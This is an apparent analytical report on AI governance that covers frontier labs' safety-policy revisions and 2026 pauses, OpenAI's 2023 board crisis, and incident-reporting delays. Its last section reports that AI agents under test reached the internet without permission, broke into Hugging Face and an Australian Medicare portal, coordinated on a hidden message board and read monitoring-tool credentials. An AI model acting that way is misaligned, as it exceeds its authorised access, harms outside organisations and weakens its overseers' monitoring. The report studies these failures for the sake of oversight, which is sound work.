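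The reasons for the changes are mostly sound. Testing every three months had pushed teams to run frequent assessments instead of developing better ones. Few employees could steal a model, and the weapons scenario that worried Anthropic required many users. The company had grown, and some of the information in its reports was very sensitive. But Rasmussen's model predicts that drift would also come with sound reasons, so these reasons cannot settle whether the changes amount to drift.

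The timing of version 2.2 is more suggestive. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put that level of safeguards into effect. A company under pressure might loosen a rule just before it has to follow it. But people also often learn what a rule requires only when they try to carry it out, which is a good time to correct mistakes.

Each entry in the log compares a version of the policy with the previous one, so gradual loosening is easy to miss, as in the code reviews that Carlucci and colleagues examined. The log is public, so anyone outside Anthropic can add up the changes. Inside the company, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change and the board approves it, but the policy does not require anyone to compare the current version with the first.

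### OpenAI's provision about rivals

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce it.

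The condition about staying more protective is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only slows one. If every other developer stays slightly safer than the least careful one, standards can still fall whenever that developer lowers its own. The requirement about overall risk is a firmer limit, although OpenAI itself judges whether a change meets it.

Both companies reason that a careless rival reduces the value of their own caution. Suppose one developer's models pose a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in a year, and a rival's pose an independent risk of 10 per cent. If the first developer pauses, the combined risk falls from 10.9 to 10 per cent. If the rival's risk were also 1 per cent, a pause would reduce the total from about 2 per cent to 1. The pause removes about one percentage point of risk in both cases. The rival's carelessness makes that reduction a smaller share of the total,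 but does not make it less worthwhile.

The argument is stronger when the two risks are not independent. Someone who wants help with a weapon and is refused by one company's model can go to another company's, so the refusal may achieve little. This does not apply when the danger is a developer losing control of its own agents, because a rival's failure would not make that accident less harmful. Separately, Anthropic argues that a developer that pauses loses influence and the ability to do safety research, but it admits that the situation it describes had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

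Rasmussen drew a different conclusion from the fact that safety depends on several parties. Others may have weakened their protections, leaving the boundary of safe operation closer than it looks, so each party has reason to be more cautious. The conclusions differ partly because Rasmussen was considering how a whole system stays safe, while an AI company deciding alone counts only the effect of its own actions.

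### The pauses of 2026

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 suggest that safety commitments did not simply weaken. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). The threshold therefore affected development as intended, although OpenAI was not certain that Astra had reached it.

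Besides stopping one kind of training for two weeks, OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' cyber skills, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Both companies had recently disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

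In September 2026, after another incident with an agent in training, OpenAI committed to pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). A few days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The *Journal* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (summarised in Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

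The shelving is the best evidence of a working control, because the company had a release date and commercial reasons to keep it, yet acted on a test result before customers had the model. The pauses are weaker evidence because most followed incidents, which in Rasmussen's terms means the companies found part of the safety boundary by crossing it.

These pauses weaken the claim that competition prevents any developer from pausing alone. Anthropic paused some of its training about six months after dropping its pledge, and OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic had said in April that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its policy did not list, so by pausing it did more than its remaining promises required. However, the pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of the companies' work, whereas the old pledge would have stopped the training of comparable models until the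 safeguards were ready. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to coordinate their pace, and the company promised to admit embedded outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Coordination is meant to address the collective action problem by binding every developer, whereas the February revision had released Anthropic from part of its own commitment.

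### Correction, oscillation or ordinary revision

Ordinary revision of these policies should follow new evidence and tighten commitments as well as loosen them, regardless of what competitors do. Part of the record fits this description. Anthropic replaced lists of required controls with a duty to argue convincingly that a model is safe. Rasmussen approved of a similar change in American workplace law. Regulators needed six to ten years to write detailed rules, so a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards served workers better. But an outside regulator enforces that duty, whereas Anthropic mostly judges its own argument and promises outside review only in limited cases or when the Trust asks for it.

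Drift would show up as companies loosening limits mostly when those limits are about to constrain them, and citing competitors as a reason. By Anthropic's own account, its February 2026 revision fits this pattern, and the OpenAI clause would fit if the company ever used it. A useful test is whether Anthropic would have made the same change without rivals. It probably would still have shortened the list of employees who receive full risk reports, but would not have removed the pause pledge.

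The pauses could mark a lasting correction or be part of a cycle like the one in the NASA simulation, where concern for safety rose after an accident and faded at about the time the shuttle flew again. The two would look the same so soon after an incident. OpenAI restarted its large run at the end of August and paused again within a month. The second pause might be part of such a cycle, or the company might be stopping each time it finds something wrong, as a good controller does.

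If the new controls are still in force after a year without a serious incident, even with a rival ahead, the correction has lasted. Rasmussen's argument about safety campaigns suggests that it will last only if something keeps counteracting cost pressure, such as a law or an agreement among developers. To check, outsiders would need figures that the companies do not regularly publish, including how many exceptions managers grant to the new controls and how much computing power safety work receives. GPT-6.1 Astra may provide an earlier sign. If OpenAI releases it, the company could show whether the model passed the test it had failed or whether the test had changed.

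## A board as safety controller: OpenAI in November 2023

Anthropic's board can now block some of the executives' decisions about risk, and at most AI companies the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. These powers work as controls only if directors can use them against executives who resist. OpenAI's directors tried to do this on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

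The public record of these events is unusually full. It includes the directors' statement, a summary of a law firm's review, and sworn testimony from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. Musk lost in May 2026, when the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict does not settle who was right about the dismissal, because Musk's claims concerned the company's purpose. The analysis below interprets this record using CAST, Leveson's method for explaining past losses, but it is not a published CAST study.

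### What the board could do on paper

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on investors' returns, to raise money for its research. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization. *How OpenAI's unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) reported that the nonprofit had full governance rights over a holding company owned by employees and investors. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) explained that shareholders could not vote the directors out, and that OpenAI's charter said the directors' first duty was to humanity.

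OpenAI's board had more freedom than most company boards. Its directors had a goal and could dismiss the chief executive, or one another, without asking any investor.

The board's independence was limited, because three of its six directors worked for the company and were people it was supposed to supervise: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University. The company claimed only that the independent directors could not hold a financial interest in OpenAI, although Mathews reported that this rule covered every director. Sutskever later testified that he had owned equity when he left the company.

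### The five days

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in their work. Sutskever and the three outsiders made the decision. They also removed Brockman from the board, expecting him to stay as an employee, but he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly heard the news one minute before the public did.

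Investors and executives spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. Talks broke down on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. By Monday evening Nadella had offered jobs to Altman and to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of the roughly 750 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a technology executive who became its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

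### What the directors were told

OpenAI's directors depended mainly on Altman, the chief executive they were supposed to supervise, for information about the company. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner called him the board's "main conduit to the company". She accused him of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying outright. She said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and that Altman did not tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he gave them inaccurate information on several occasions about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked.

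Toner repeated the point about ChatGPT under oath and added that she was used to the board not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). The launch is probably her most famous example and one of the weaker ones. A commenter on the forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)* noted that OpenAI had regarded it as a low-key research preview, and that developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022. If so, an executive might reasonably have thought the launch too minor to mention to the board. The commenter added that much depends on what else Altman was telling the directors at the time.

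OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed new models before release. McCauley testified that Altman once told the directors that three variants of a model had been through this review when only one had, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

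Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he regretted what he called misunderstandings (California Insider, *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*). When Musk's lawyer asked him about the former directors' accusations, he mostly said he was unaware of them or asked to see the specific testimony (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

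An investigation by the law firm WilmerHale might have resolved these conflicts. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' statement of 17 November had accurately recounted their decision and reasons. This confirms what the directors thought but does not establish that Altman had misled them. OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check the individual accusations against the documents.

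In October 2023 the outside directors gained a second source of information. Toner said that two executives came forward with their own experiences of Altman, described a toxic atmosphere and supported their account with screenshots. Sutskever explained his part in an October 2025 deposition, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He sent the memo to the three outside directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

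Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. One part of the memo dealt with the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the incident that Murati later described in court. Sutskever had not asked the lawyer involved whether the story was true, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He had not spoken to several other colleagues named in the memo, because it "didn't occur" to him, and he did not recall any director suggesting it. He told the lawyers that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

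The directors therefore had one channel that ran through Altman, whom they no longer believed, and another that ran largely through Murati, whose account nobody had checked. The memo contained many screenshots, but its reliability depended heavily on one person's selection. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Murati has since testified under oath that Altman was at times deceptive and would tell two people opposite things. Her testimony makes the memo more credible today than it was in November 2023.

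Former employees were a possible third source, but some had signed agreements under which they could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Altman called this embarrassing and said he had not known about it and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The threat may still have discouraged people from warning the directors.

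### What the directors believed

The four directors' shared belief about how Altman would respond to any challenge explains their secrecy and much of their haste. Toner said they were sure that he would do everything in his power to undermine the board as soon as he had an inkling of their plan. Sutskever kept the memo from him because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions.

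Their beliefs about everyone else were less accurate. WilmerHale found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". An outside director who attends a few meetings a year could easily misjudge the mood of the staff, but Sutskever was a co-founder who worked among them. Perhaps few people had told him what they thought of Altman, or he overestimated how many shared his view.

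Accounts also differ on whether the dispute was about safety. WilmerHale concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. Toner had similarly told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the issue was trust (Fortune, 2023). But the *New York Times* reported during the crisis that Sutskever worried Altman was bringing products to market too quickly.

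The first two accounts are compatible with the testimony about the deployment safety board. The directors complained that they could not find out whether the safety reviews were taking place, though apparently no particular model had alarmed them. In STAMP this is a safety problem, whether or not anything dangerous has happened yet, because the controller has lost reliable feedback about a safeguard. WilmerHale's summary instead treats it as a matter of trust.

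### Too little between a question and a dismissal

The directors' strongest control action was to dismiss Altman, and they had little success with anything milder. Toner said they had been trying to set up better board-level structures and processes, but she did not describe any that improved their information. They also had the formal power to have the deployment safety board report to them directly, appoint an outside chair, hire a law firm to test the accusations, or put Altman on leave while it did so. WilmerHale criticised them for dismissing him quickly, without notice to key stakeholders, a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

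The directors' view of Altman made each of these steps look dangerous, because each would have alerted him. They also had some reason to think that their majority might not last, since one change of mind would have tied the six-member board. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to Toner, Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever thought the paper came close to being "obviously inappropriate" for a director to write, and testified that he had at one point supported her removal. Weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

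This makes the directors' haste understandable, but not wise. Within a few days, outside lawyers could have spoken to the people named in the memo, starting with those least likely to tell Altman. The directors would then have had evidence to show the staff if the accusations held up, and could have called off the firing if they did not.

The board's dual role made the problem worse. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that the law makes the board responsible for the conduct of the business, with the chief executive as its delegate, and also requires it to monitor him. To direct the company, a board needs a chief executive it can trust to carry out its decisions, but to monitor him it needs information that he does not control. OpenAI's directors relied on Altman both to carry out their decisions and to keep them informed about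 the company, so once they stopped trusting him they could neither direct it nor monitor it.

Sutskever blamed the rushed process on the board's inexperience "in board matters". He was answering questions from OpenAI's lawyer, whose client benefits if the old directors look amateurish. He also still had a financial interest in the company and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. But his answer is consistent with WilmerHale's findings about the process, and it counts against him as much as against the other directors.

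### Why the dismissal did not hold

WilmerHale found that the board's decision to remove Altman was within its broad discretion, though his conduct had not required it. But the directors lacked power over the people who had to go on working under that decision.

The first of these people were the staff, about 93 per cent of whom threatened to leave. Microsoft's offer made this threat believable, since they could continue similar work at a well-funded company. Microsoft also had power over OpenAI that did not appear in OpenAI's governance documents. According to reporting that Mathews quotes, OpenAI trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres. Confino described Microsoft's ability to withhold this computing power as a "trump card". Nothing in these accounts suggests that Microsoft threatened to withhold it, and with the staff ready to move, Microsoft had no need to.

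The staff also had a financial reason to sign the letter. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, in which investors would buy employees' shares, and Toner said that some employees stood to make a lot of money from it. She did not think that greed explained the letter. She said that people also loved their teams and wanted to keep their jobs, and that early on they heard that the only options were Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. Others, she said, had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him once his return looked likely. Nobody has measured how many people signed for each reason, and it is hard to tell from the signatures who signed out of fear.

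The directors made all of this worse by explaining very little. Their statement gave no examples of what Altman had concealed. Shear, whom they had chosen, threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Murati campaigned for Altman's return while she was interim chief executive. The secrecy that let the directors act also left no executive, investor or manager ready to defend the decision on Friday afternoon.

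The OpenAI board needed willing engineers and a willing supplier of computing power, just as Bear Stearns needed willing lenders. In both cases the controller kept its formal authority throughout the collapse.

Toner and McCauley argued more broadly in the *Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They have an interest in blaming the incentives rather than their own handling of the dismissal, and one failure at one company cannot show that a better-prepared board would also have lost. But the pressure they describe did exist, and the 2019 structure had given investors no votes in order to keep it out.

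### Did the staff and Microsoft correct a mistake?

Many people at OpenAI would instead say that the directors made a bad decision on thin evidence, and that people who knew the company better forced them to reverse it before it caused a disaster. In this account, the letter would be a balancing force that worked, which is consistent with STAMP because the model includes culture and self-interest among a system's controls.

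A fair amount of evidence supports it. The directors had not tested the memo's claims. WilmerHale did not think Altman's conduct required his removal, and the new directors unanimously backed him after hearing its findings. Even the executives who had supplied the evidence against him helped bring him back.

Yet the people who reversed the decision knew less about the reasons for it than the people who had made it. Most employees had seen neither the memo nor the screenshots. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety-review episode, he said no. The committee that commissioned WilmerHale consisted of Taylor and Summers (OpenAI, 2023), and both got their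 board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

The stronger objection to this correction is that the letter, the job offers and the share sale would have had the same effect if the directors had been entirely right. If they had discovered that Altman was hiding a dangerous model but had been unable to say so publicly, employees would still have feared for their jobs and shares, and Microsoft would still have wanted to protect its investment. A useful check on a controller has to respond differently to good and bad decisions, and it is hard to see how this one could have.

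The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a loss. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Sutskever thought she could be right in extreme circumstances, but not in these. He also testified that the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The talks were very short and ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised. Most employees saw the end of OpenAI as the accident to prevent, but a director whose duty was to humanity could, at least in theory, accept it.

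On the public evidence, the criticism of the directors' methods is justified. The claim that they were wrong about Altman is much less certain, because the fullest examination of it has not been published.

### The arrangements since then

In March 2024, OpenAI's new board announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, new governance guidelines and more board committees. The hotline lets warnings reach the directors without passing through the chief executive. Altman rejoined the board at the same time, so he again helps supervise the company he runs.

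The structure changed more fundamentally in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of a new for-profit company, and it received about a quarter of that company's shares. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require additional safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The old board lacked this kind of intermediate action, which lets directors with doubts about one model hold it back without removing the chief executive.

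Some of the old weaknesses remain. When the new structure took effect, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation would have had to overrule its own members to discipline the company. The Foundation's wealth now depends heavily on the company's value, much as the FDA relies on fees from drug makers. The committee still gets much of its information from the executives whose models it reviews. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's training pauses of August 2026.

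Anthropic had chosen a different design before the crisis. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, selects a share of the directors that grows over time to a majority. The Trust appoints directors who could dismiss the chief executive, but does not do so itself. This extra step makes a sudden dismissal less likely, but would also slow a necessary one. The Trust can use its milder powers, such as demanding an outside review, without starting a fight over who runs the company.

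Anthropic's shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. OpenAI's investors had no such right in 2023, but they still got much of what they wanted through the staff and the computing contract. Because Anthropic's override is written into the rules, the trustees at least know where their authority ends. But the override also gives them a reason to avoid decisions that would unite the shareholders against them, including some that safety might require.

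Neither design stops employees from resigning or a rival from hiring them. Directors who expect to use their strongest power can prepare for this, for example by checking the evidence beforehand, agreeing with an interim chief executive on what to tell staff on the first day, and making sure the company does not depend on one supplier for its computing. OpenAI's directors had done none of this when they published their statement in 2023.

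## Late and missing reports: the AI agent incidents of 2026

OpenAI's directors in 2023 distrusted the executive who supplied most of their information, but in 2026 the company's problem was that for days or weeks it did not know what its own AI systems had done. The systems were agents, AI models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, and they broke into other organisations' computers while OpenAI was testing them. In June an agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July a large group of other agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

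News of an AI agent incident can be late because nobody notices the incident (detection), because the people who notice do not reach anyone who would act (internal escalation), or because the company knows and does not tell the people affected (outside notification). Each of these delays adds to control latency. The dates below come from published accounts, but sorting the delays this way is an interpretation, not a finding of a published CAST study.

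### Hugging Face: warnings that went no further

The attack ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. The table combines Hugging Face's public statement with the chronology in the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Who learned what | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The team's own observation |
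| 27 June | On-call staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in a test of hacking skills, and advised that the test could continue | Automated alert |
| 5 July | Responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal server, and took it offline | Automated alert after the server failed |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face found and contained the attack, then told law enforcement | Its own monitoring |
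| 16 July | The public learned of an attack by an unidentified AI agent system | Hugging Face's website |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders linked strange activity on its own network to the hacking test and began to stop it | Automated alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | Direct contact |
| 21 July | The public learned the same | OpenAI's website |
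| 26 August | The public learned of the warnings in May and June | Reports by OpenAI and outside researchers |

Hugging Face detected the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes monitoring that uses language models to pick real threats out of routine security records. The company ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew of it (iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). This account fits OpenAI's own chronology.

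OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, and staff at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on its own network, but readers could easily think OpenAI had caught the attack.

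For four days after 16 July, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker but did not know whose model had carried them out, while OpenAI did not know what its agents had done outside its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as stolen. The name of an OpenAI server had also turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, though it is unclear when anyone there noticed it. The two security teams made the connection by comparing their findings, and no standing arrangement existed to bring them together sooner.

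Some of the feedback was missing because OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards and automated reviewers that its products use to check agents' actions, in order to measure the models' full hacking ability. It later ran the automated reviewer on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is weaker evidence than a live detection because OpenAI was testing its own tool on cases it already knew about.

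Internal escalation took the most time. The team's observation in May came more than six weeks before the attack, the June alert two weeks before, and the July alert six days before. OpenAI concedes in its report that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, later counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on such a board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

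OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. A test of hacking skills is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so they may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working. OpenAI explains the wider failure by saying that such behaviour does not fit neatly into either "safety" or "security" incidents and can take several specialist teams to recognise. It writes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

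The 5 July response also included a halt that ended too soon, the case that neither Mylius nor Carlucci and colleagues listed. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. The responders had fixed the weakness they knew about but did not yet understand how the agents were cooperating.

On 19 July, the first steps to stop the test came five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. The controlled process had therefore reached the equipment that supplied the feedback. OpenAI has since set the 30-minute limit for clearing such alerts.

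OpenAI was quicker, by comparison, to notify outsiders. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, when its investigation had barely started. It also found that agents had used four accounts on other services during the attack, and said on 28 July that it was notifying the owners of affected services directly.

### Medicare: slow at both ends

The Medicare case came to light because the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to review earlier tests and training runs, eventually billions of them. By 12 August its security team had recorded that an agent researching medical spending had got into the Medicare portal in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts, tabled in the Australian parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. The table adds two dates from Guardian reporting relayed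 by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Times are Australian.

| Date | Who learned what | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am (18 June in the US) | Nobody noticed the intrusion | None |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded it | Review of past runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Email to an inbox for tips from the public |
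| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security team opened the email | Daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency | Internal tests, then a notification |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | Government messages |
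| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details | Direct contact |
| 24 September | The public | Prime minister's press conference |

The delay is usually given as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September, but those dates come from different time zones. In Australian time it was just under 83 days. OpenAI's review took at most 54 days to detect the event, and notification took at least 29 more. The record shows no separate delay in escalation, but it also does not show when OpenAI's senior leaders learned of the event. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived and said that Altman did not mention the breach. It is unclear whether Altman knew of it.

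OpenAI detected the intrusion first, and Australia never detected it independently. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI attributed the time between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a parliamentary inquiry another reason, saying that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

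Neither reason explains why the same company had disclosed the Hugging Face attack within a day, based on preliminary findings. One difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was certain to keep looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in Australia knew there was anything to find. The Australian breach was also smaller. The agent obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Staff working through billions of old runs may well have dealt with larger breaches first.

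The Australian government was responsible for the second half of the delay. Services Australia took a day and a half to open the email, five days to confirm the weakness and twelve to ask OpenAI any questions, although OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI had described the matter as a "security vulnerability", and the email went to an inbox where members of the public report vulnerabilities. At least at first, the agency treated it as a flaw to verify and repair, not as a report that an AI company's agent had already been inside its systems. OpenAI's on-call staff had probably made a similar mistake in June, when they treated an unfamiliar event as a familiar kind of problem.

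Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended internet use. He said this allowed the company to warn New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours, about a week before the hearing. If the new practice lasts, it will shorten the time taken to detect and report incidents, but one case under heavy public attention is weak evidence that it will last.

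### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Three other developers disclosed that their models had entered real systems during tests. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026). Axios reported that Meta made a similar admission in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. By late September Google had acknowledged that a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies in May, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare*, which describes Google as at least the fourth developer to admit such an event.

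OpenAI is therefore not the only company with this problem, or the only one whose incidents became public late. Anthropic's earliest case became public after about three months or more, and Google's after as many as four. Both delays were longer than OpenAI's in the Hugging Face case and roughly equal to its delay in the Medicare case. But these reports give no dates for when Anthropic, Meta or Google discovered the incidents, so their delays cannot be divided into detection, escalation and notification, as they can in OpenAI's two cases.

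All these admissions followed Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July. The link is explicit in OpenAI's case. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that the company had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack. The search found no intrusions into Australian government websites. One victim with good monitoring seems to have prompted searches across the industry, at companies that already held the relevant records. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no such incidents, or may not have searched for them.

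### What the reporting laws would have changed

California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The 15-day reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, as OpenAI has, promise a first report within 2 days of learning that their model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

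The table applies these limits to the two cases as if each law had been in force and covered them, counting from 20 July for Hugging Face and 12 August for Medicare.

| Rule | Report goes to | Hugging Face deadline | Medicare deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, 15 days | California's emergency office | 4 August | 27 August |
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | New York State | 23 July | 15 August |
| EU Code, 5 days | The EU's AI Office | 25 July | 17 August |
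| What OpenAI did | The organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |

In the Hugging Face incident, no deadline would have saved any time, since OpenAI had told the victim and the public before the shortest one expired. In the Medicare incident, the deadlines would have produced a report two to nearly four weeks earlier, but it would have gone to Sacramento, Albany or Brussels. Services Australia would have heard only if an official there had passed it on. In control terms, these laws create feedback to the developer's regulators, but not to the organisation that needs to repair its system and look for damage.

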